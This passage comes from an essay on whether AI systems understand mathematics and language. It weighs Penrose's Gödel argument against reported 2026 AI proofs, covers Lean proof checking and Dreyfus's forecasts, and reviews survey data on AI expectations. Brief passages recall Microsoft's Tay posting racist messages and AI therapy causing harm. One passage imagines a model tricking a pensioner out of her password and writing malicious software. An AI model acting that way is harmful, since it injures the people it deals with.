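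IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he also admitted he had only a limited grasp of some of the mathematics. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also reports him saying that no human yet fully understands the proof.

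### Cleverness and understanding

These results count heavily against Penrose's prediction. If computers visibly lacked mathematical understanding, we would expect the lack to show on problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Alpöge's guidance clearly mattered to the Riemann proof, and a defender of Penrose could say that Alpöge supplied the understanding behind it. But nobody guided OpenAI's model towards algebraic number theory. The defender could also say that the models borrowed their understanding from the human mathematics in their training text. They certainly learned from that text, as students do, but it didn't contain these proofs.

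Gangloff (2026) makes a more specific objection in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, arguing that current models search for and recombine existing ideas but don't invent new kinds of concept. Évariste Galois's work is an example of such invention. Other mathematicians had shown that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Galois explained why some of these equations can still be solved that way by associating each equation with a group, a new kind of mathematical object. Gangloff notes that the best-known AI discoveries were mostly constructions or counterexamples, which settle a question without reorganising a field.

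He wrote this in August 2026, and the Riemann proof doesn't fit the pattern, because it establishes something about infinitely many cases instead of producing one example. It is unclear whether the proof contains a new concept. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who found mostly familiar ideas in an earlier OpenAI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. On a first look, he thought the full proof was completely different. Gangloff may still be right about inventions like Galois's, but he calls his account of how the models work a conjecture. That account is also about current models, so it doesn't support a permanent limit on computers.

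Penrose recently called AI "artificial cleverness", which fits his view that understanding requires awareness, so a machine without it understands nothing, however good its proofs are. But this is hard to reconcile with his 2012 foreword, where he argued that consciousness evolved because understanding is useful, and doesn't merely accompany thinking that would work just as well without it. If cleverness without awareness is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then mathematics at the highest level doesn't require what Penrose calls understanding. He would then be much closer to Searle, who accepted that machines could have any ability.

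In September 2026, Aaronson rejected Penrose's claim that Gödel's theorem prevents AI from working, and said that most experts reject it too. He pointed out that nobody had to build self-reference into language models to make them work. But he treated consciousness as a separate, open question, and allowed that Penrose might be right to connect it with exotic physics in the brain.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields medallists objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* similarly describes proofs as valuable because they provide understanding as well as certainty.

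Alpöge said his code for the Riemann proof "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, and no readable explanation of the whole argument existed when he released it. By contrast, the mathematician Thomas Bloom thought the unit distance proof had taught people that number theory has much more to offer geometry than they suspected. In both cases, the worry is that people may not understand a proof. Whether the machine understands it is a separate question, so the medallists' statement is not evidence for Penrose.

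### A language model with a proof checker

The proofs of 2026 don't refute Penrose's in-principle claim, because each fits within some formal system. For the Riemann proof, unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports a check by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. They are therefore theorems of a single, known formal system, and Gödel's theorem never implied that a machine couldn't prove them.

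Penrose's own example of human insight has the same limitation. Goodstein's theorem concerns sequences of numbers that seem to grow without end. To start one from 4, write 4 as 2<sup>2</sup>, change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1, which gives 3<sup>3</sup> − 1 = 26. Then write 26 in terms of 3s, change every 3 to a 4 and subtract 1 again, which gives 41. The next number is 60. But the sequence eventually reaches 0, whatever number it starts from. The proof replaces the 2s, 3s and 4s with the infinite ordinal ω, which gives a decreasing sequence of ordinals, and such a sequence can't go on forever.

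Goodstein's theorem can't be proved in Peano arithmetic, and Penrose took people's ability to see that it is true as a sign of understanding beyond computation. But a machine can prove the theorem in a stronger system. The same is true of any particular theorem a mathematician might offer as an example, since a machine can use whatever axioms the mathematician relied on.

A language model paired with Lean still has a Gödel limit. The model writes a possible proof, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms of L. The kernel accepts only theorems of L, so if L is consistent, the kernel will never accept a proof of L's Gödel sentence, G(L). The same limit would apply to a larger model, or to a human mathematician whose proofs all had to pass the same kernel.

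Outside the kernel, the model can do what a mathematician does:

1. It can write out G(L) and prove in L that if L is consistent, then G(L) is true.
2. It can argue that L is consistent. For example, it can cite a proof by Mario Carneiro, described in *Lean4Lean* (2024), that Lean is consistent if standard set theory is still consistent with added axioms for certain extremely large infinite sets.
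3. It can add the statement that L is consistent as a new axiom and have Lean check the resulting proof of G(L).

The last step is risky because Lean lets users add any axiom, including false ones. That is why it mattered that Sutherland found no extra axioms in the Riemann proof. The argument in step 2 may persuade us that the new axiom is true, but it relies on a stronger theory whose consistency we also have to trust, and a mathematician who accepts G(L) takes the same risk.

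Mint reports that two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. By Gödel's second theorem, the checkers' formal system, L, can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. The proofs about the checkers must therefore either rely on assumptions beyond L or show only that the checkers apply L's rules correctly.

The computer scientist John McCarthy anticipated much of this. In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, McCarthy (1995) objected that Penrose implicitly denied machines two kinds of reasoning that Penrose himself used. One was reasoning about formal systems in general, not just within one. The other was reaching conclusions that new information might overturn. McCarthy thought mathematicians had come to accept some of their axioms this way. In *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, McCarthy (2006) recalled an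 imaginary dialogue from an earlier review, in which a program offers to use any formalisation of arithmetic Penrose likes if he supplies the confidence that it is consistent.

A model that kept adding axioms would still be running one program, so Gödel's theorem would limit it unless it sometimes made mistakes. Mathematicians also choose new axioms by judgement and sometimes get them wrong, as Frege did, so this limit doesn't show that they can do better than the model. Penrose would answer that mathematicians can recognise a mistake by an ideal standard that no machine has. His Gödel argument already relied on that assumption, and the proofs of 2026 give no independent reason to believe it.

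### Accurate, trusted and human-level systems

Panigrahy and Sharan used Gödel's reasoning to prove a more modest limit on AI. They consider a system that may answer a question or say "don't know", and they define three properties:

- **Accurate.** The system never gives a false answer.
- **Trusted.** Some group of people assumes that the system is accurate. They may be mistaken.
- **Human-level.** Whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

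They prove that no system can have all three properties. In the simplest version of the proof, a system A always gives some response when somebody asks whether a program is certain to halt. The proof uses a program that asks A about itself:

1. The program asks A, "Will this program halt?"
2. If A answers "yes", the program runs forever.
3. If A gives any other response, the program halts at once.
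4. A "yes" would therefore be false, so an accurate A never gives that answer.
5. It follows that the program halts.

People who trust A can follow these steps and conclude that the program halts. A can't give that answer without making it false, so these people can solve a problem that A can't.

The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or that might never respond. Another version adds a time limit. For any number *T*, there is a program that people can easily show won't halt within *T* steps, while an accurate A has to run for nearly *T* steps before it can give that answer. If *T* is 10<sup>100</sup>, no real computer could run for that many steps.

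The theorem is correct, but it is weaker evidence of human superiority than the term "human-level" suggests. A can't give the right answer because the program queries A, not because A is a machine. A second AI system that trusted A could follow the same five steps and correctly answer that the program halts. If we told A that it is accurate, it could follow the argument too, but it still couldn't announce the conclusion. McCullough's woman with a probe in her brain was in the same position, since everyone else in the room could correctly answer a question about her that she couldn't.

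The definition of "human-level" is also very strict, because a system that fails on one specially designed problem doesn't qualify, even if it solves every other problem people can solve. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that such a system could still be very useful. They don't claim that human reasoning is superior, and they distinguish their result from the argument of Lucas and Penrose, which was meant to apply to every machine.

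Their theorem applies to a language model whose answers count only if Lean accepts them, provided Lean is accurate and people trust it. It doesn't apply to a model that answers freely, because such a model sometimes makes false claims. Having the model say "don't know" more often could make it accurate, but it would then have to leave some questions to others.

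## How views about understanding shape forecasts of capability

People often argue from what machines lack to what machines will never do. The reasoning usually goes like this:

1. These systems don't understand anything.
2. Tasks of a certain kind, such as translating a novel, require understanding.
3. So these systems will never do tasks of that kind.

The argument works only if "understand" has the same meaning in both premises, and often it doesn't. Someone who accepts premise 1 because of the Chinese Room means that the machine lacks conscious understanding. Premise 2 is plausible because translating an unfamiliar story requires working out what each sentence means, which takes functional understanding. A machine might use what it knows correctly in new cases without being aware of anything, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

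Keeping to one meaning makes the argument valid, but then at least one premise needs much more support:

| Meaning in both premises | "These systems don't understand" | "The task requires understanding" |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious understanding | Searle and Penrose argue for this, and no experiment can yet settle it | Penrose believes this, but Searle doesn't |
| Functional understanding | Experiments can test this, and the answer varies between models and tasks | Plausible for any task full of new cases |

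Evidence that current models don't understand something also doesn't show that later models never will. An experiment that finds a gap in one model's functional understanding is evidence about that model. To forecast the same gap in later models, we need a reason to think that nobody will close it.

The MIT researcher Seymour Papert described this confusion as early as 1968. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he observed that discussions of whether a mechanical chess champion or secretary was feasible "easily and frequently" turned into discussions of whether it would have "inner experience". He asked his readers to resist this shift.

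In 2020, Bishop gave three arguments that computation can't produce a mind: the Chinese Room, Penrose's Gödel argument and one of his own. His own argument starts from the fact that a program running over a fixed period with known inputs goes through a fixed list of states. A car's milometer also goes through a list of states, so we can pair each of its readings with a state of the program. If going through the program's states were enough to produce a sensation, Bishop argued, the milometer would have that sensation too, and so would a rock. He found this absurd and concluded that no program produces sensations. A common objection is that the milometer matches only what the program happened to do, not what it would have done with a different input.

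The milometer argument is about sensation and, whether or not it is correct, sets no limit on what a program can do. Neither does the Chinese Room. Yet Bishop forecast an "unbridgeable gap" between the problem-solving abilities of machines and people. Only the Gödel argument could support such a gap, and he described it without defending it against its critics.

### What each position predicts

| Position | Forecast about ability | What would count against it |
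|---|---|---|
| Searle: no program is enough for a mind | None, since a program might do everything people do | No test of ability |
| Strong AI: the right program is enough for a mind | None, since nobody may ever find the right program | No test of ability |
| Penrose: understanding is not computable | A ceiling for every ordinary computer | A computer that matched people at everything |
| A particular system lacks functional understanding | Particular failures, for instance when someone changes a familiar puzzle | Success at those tasks |

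Penrose made his forecast unusually explicit in an interview with Kam Patel, *The ascendancy of man* (1995). He said it was "simply wrong" that neural networks, if trained for long enough, would develop qualities that look like human understanding. His usual reason was that understanding requires consciousness. We can check the forecast because it is about how networks appear from outside, and the conversations and proofs they now produce show that it has failed. His view that these networks are not conscious could still be right.

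### Early optimism

A belief that minds are programs is also a poor basis for forecasts. In 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, declared that machines could already think, learn and create. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and another would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess forecast took 40 years to come true.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus collected examples of such optimism in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation. One reviewer had praised a geometry program for a proof that "the greatest mathematicians of 2000 years have failed to notice". The theorem was that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, and Pappus of Alexandria had found the same proof in about AD 300. The program's creator wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted that machines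 would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but machines were not doing so by then.

Marvin Minsky, who led MIT's AI laboratory, predicted in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence "within a generation". By 1982 he was calling it one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

### Dreyfus on chess

Dreyfus set aside the question of whether a robot could be conscious and asked what digital computers could be programmed to do. He thought people rely on three abilities that no digital computer could have:

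- **Fringe consciousness.** A chess player senses which part of the board is interesting before counting out any moves.
- **Telling the essential from the accidental.** A person facing a messy problem sees which features matter.
- **Tolerating ambiguity.** A speaker makes a word only as precise as the situation requires.

Despite the name of the first, all three are ways of handling information, so Dreyfus's doubts were about functional understanding. He used them to sort intelligent activities into four areas:

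| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation | Programmable | As he expected |
| Simple formal problems | Noughts and crosses, draughts | Programmable | As he expected |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go, difficult theorems | Programmable "to only a small extent" | Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AI produced major proofs in 2026 |
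| Everyday, non-formal activities | Riddles, ordinary language, recognising varied patterns | "Totally intractable" | Language models converse and translate |

Dreyfus had also named four fields where he thought research had stalled. In *Alchemy and AI* (May 2024), Wollowski judged that neural networks outperformed people in three of them: game playing, translation and pattern recognition. The exception was problem solving, where progress has been rapid since then.

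The dispute about chess shows how hard it can be to hold someone to a forecast. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten one in 1960. Papert then arranged for Dreyfus to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. The program won easily, and a newsletter printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence underneath. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

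He repeated this on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer in May 1997, the day after Deep Blue's victory. He added that he had always said computers could play world-champion chess in principle, because chess is a formal game, cut off from the rest of life. Dennett, the other philosopher on the programme, accused him of moving the goalposts.

Dreyfus was right about the sentence. He also wrote in his report that complex formal problems were the same in principle as simple ones, but he added that "the boundary is near" and that significant developments in areas such as chess would require an entirely different sort of computer. That forecast was wrong, because Deep Blue was a faster computer of the same sort.

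Papert pointed out in 1968 that Dreyfus had mistaken the failures of particular programs, on the small computers of the time, for limits on all digital computers. Dreyfus never asked what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. The same question applies to anyone who finds a fault in today's language models and expects it to be permanent.

Someone could believe that machines can think and still be pessimistic about computer chess. McDermott, who rejected Penrose's argument, admits in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that he told his students in 1996 that computers were many years away from challenging the best players, a forecast that proved wrong within about a year.

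### Dreyfus on common sense

Dreyfus's claims about common sense have held up better. Around 1970, researchers began to struggle with programs meant to understand children's stories, because the programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. Minsky had hoped that a few hundred thousand facts would be enough.

In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus explained the failure through an account of skill. A beginner follows rules, such as changing into second gear at ten miles an hour. An expert recognises a huge number of situations and responds to each without consulting a rule. By one estimate, a chess master can distinguish about 50,000 types of position. When programmers ask experts for their rules, the experts recall the ones they learned as beginners, so a program that follows those rules will be competent at best. Common sense is the same kind of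 skill. Children learn how water behaves by playing with it for years, not by memorising facts about liquids.

In about 1997, the brothers expected that by the end of the century researchers would give up trying to build intelligent computers from rules. Rule-based programs survived in some uses, but the forecast was right about where general AI would come from. Today's leading systems are neural networks that learn from enormous numbers of examples, which is much closer to the brothers' account of expertise than to the rule-based programs they criticised.

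On The NewsHour, Dennett challenged Hubert Dreyfus to name something that Cog, a robot at MIT, would never do. Dreyfus answered that Cog would never understand natural language if it worked by symbolic rules. He saw no reason why a computer that simulated neurons couldn't be intelligent. His claim about Cog is much narrower than the one he made in 1965, when he thought no digital computer could handle everyday language. Language models are evidence against the 1965 claim, because they run on digital computers, but not against the later one.

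He also told The NewsHour that we make sense of everyday life through our bodies and emotions, in ways nobody can fully write down as facts. The evidence seemed to support him for a long time. According to Live Science's *What Is Intelligence?*, computers were still struggling with common sense in 2017. Language models have since learned a good deal of it from text, without having bodies, but they still make odd mistakes, such as expecting a shopper to complain about mould she can't see.

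### Forecasts from the language-model period

Bishop made three forecasts in his 2020 paper that we can compare with events, all because he thought machines lack genuine understanding. He had seen Apple's Siri mishandle a request to add "a litre of books" to a shopping list. He also described Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post racist messages within a day of its release in 2016.

| Forecast in 2020 | Position in late 2026 |
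|---|---|
| General AI remains "as far away as ever" | Wrong: the best models are general AI, or close to it, for computer tasks whose results people can check |
| Machines will not easily transfer knowledge between domains | Mostly wrong: one model can write software, prove theorems and plan a business, though transfer still fails in some tests |
| Chatbots will always be prone to outrageous behaviour like Tay's | Partly right so far: chatbots still cause harm |

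On the third forecast, The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* notes that the use of AI as a therapist has already done real damage. But Bishop explained Tay's behaviour by saying that it had no idea who Hitler was or what genocide meant. Current models can explain both at length, so harmful behaviour today must often have other causes.

Aaronson says that he and many other readers of Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) concluded that intelligence would have a lot to do with self-reference, but engineers never had to build self-reference into language models. Hofstadter has said that the models' success stunned him.

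Forecasts from this period have also been too optimistic. In early 2025, the research organisation METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. The programmers predicted that AI tools would make them about 24% faster. They took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards still believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved since then, but the experiment shows that people can misjudge how much a system helps them even after using it.

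This is a reason for caution about more recent estimates. METR (2026) asked people how much AI increased the value of their work. They estimated that AI multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast that it would multiply it by 2.5 in March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier results.

### What people expect now

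*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of Anthropic's staff with those of American adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* gives the sample sizes and the result of a repeat survey in September. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) used a different milestone. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events.

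| Who answered | When (2026) | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,334 Anthropic staff | August | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% expect it |
| 10,980 US adults | August | The same | 39% expect it |
| 7,613 US adults | September | The same | 44% expect it |
| The institute's experts | April–May | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median date 2050 |
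| The institute's superforecasters | April–May | The same | Median date 2047 |

The institute's dates are based on the assumption that the milestone will arrive this century. They don't necessarily conflict with the staff's optimism, because making one great discovery requires much less than beating top professionals at every desk job. The panel also answered before most of the mathematical results of 2026.

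Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while American workers expected 28%. The staff know the technology well, but they also work for a company that sells it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that AI experts expected generative AI to assist with 80% of US work hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%.

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. In it, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to general AI. Some may have thought that these approaches can't produce understanding, while others may have been thinking of memory, reliability or cost.

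None of these results shows whether respondents think AI understands anything, so the link between beliefs about understanding and forecasts rests on argument rather than data. Other influences on forecasts are easier to see. According to The New Indian Express's *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most*, a survey of about 9,700 Claude users found that those who delegated more work to Claude expected it to take over a larger share in the coming year. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share of their work that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did.

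A survey could measure the link by asking separately whether AI is aware of what words mean and whether it can use what it knows correctly in new situations. Researchers could then compare the forecasts of people who agree on the second question but disagree on the first. If those who deny that AI is aware give lower forecasts, some of them may be confusing the two kinds of understanding. Penrose's followers would be an exception, since they have an argument for connecting awareness with ability.

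### Dismissing a capable system

The text a model predicts might be a joke, working software or an instruction to transfer money, so dismissing a system because it "only predicts text" is a practical error. The phrase describes how a model produces its output and leaves open what that output can do. It also applies equally to a model that memorised its answers and one that worked them out.

Chess players met the same attitude. Kasparov's adviser, Frederic Friedel, told The NewsHour that, as Kasparov saw it, people call a brilliant game played from behind a curtain intelligent if the player turns out to be human, but number crunching if it turns out to be a box. In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, Dennett rejected the claim that Deep Blue's search was entirely unlike what Kasparov's brain did. But Kasparov would still have lost even if the methods had nothing in common.

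The same reasoning applies to harm. Suppose two programs act identically, but only one is conscious. If either tricks a pensioner into giving away her password, she loses the same savings. A system's power to do harm depends on what it can do and what people let it control, not on whether it is conscious. If Penrose is right that consciousness changes behaviour, tests of behaviour can detect the change. Consciousness matters much more to the question of whether people could harm the machine.

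Someone who is sure that Searle is right has no reason to worry less about a machine that plans, persuades and writes malicious software as well as any person.

### Trusting a fluent one

The opposite error is to trust a system because it seems to understand. Highfield (2026), in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, warns that "seeming like a mind is not the same as having one". He cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who compares seeing minds in chatbots to seeing Jesus in burnt toast.

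That warning is about consciousness, but fluent language can also mislead us about functional understanding. When a colleague explains a tax rule clearly, we expect her to apply it correctly. We can't rely on that with a language model. GPT-4o, for example, failed to follow a rhyme scheme it had just explained. A manager who only asks a model to explain the tax rule hasn't tested whether the model can apply it.

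A feeling that the system is helping is also weak evidence, as programmers in METR's study found. The best check is to try the system on the actual job, including unusual cases, and have someone compare the results with the truth. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes will learn more by checking 200 summaries against the notes than by asking the model what it knows about medicine.
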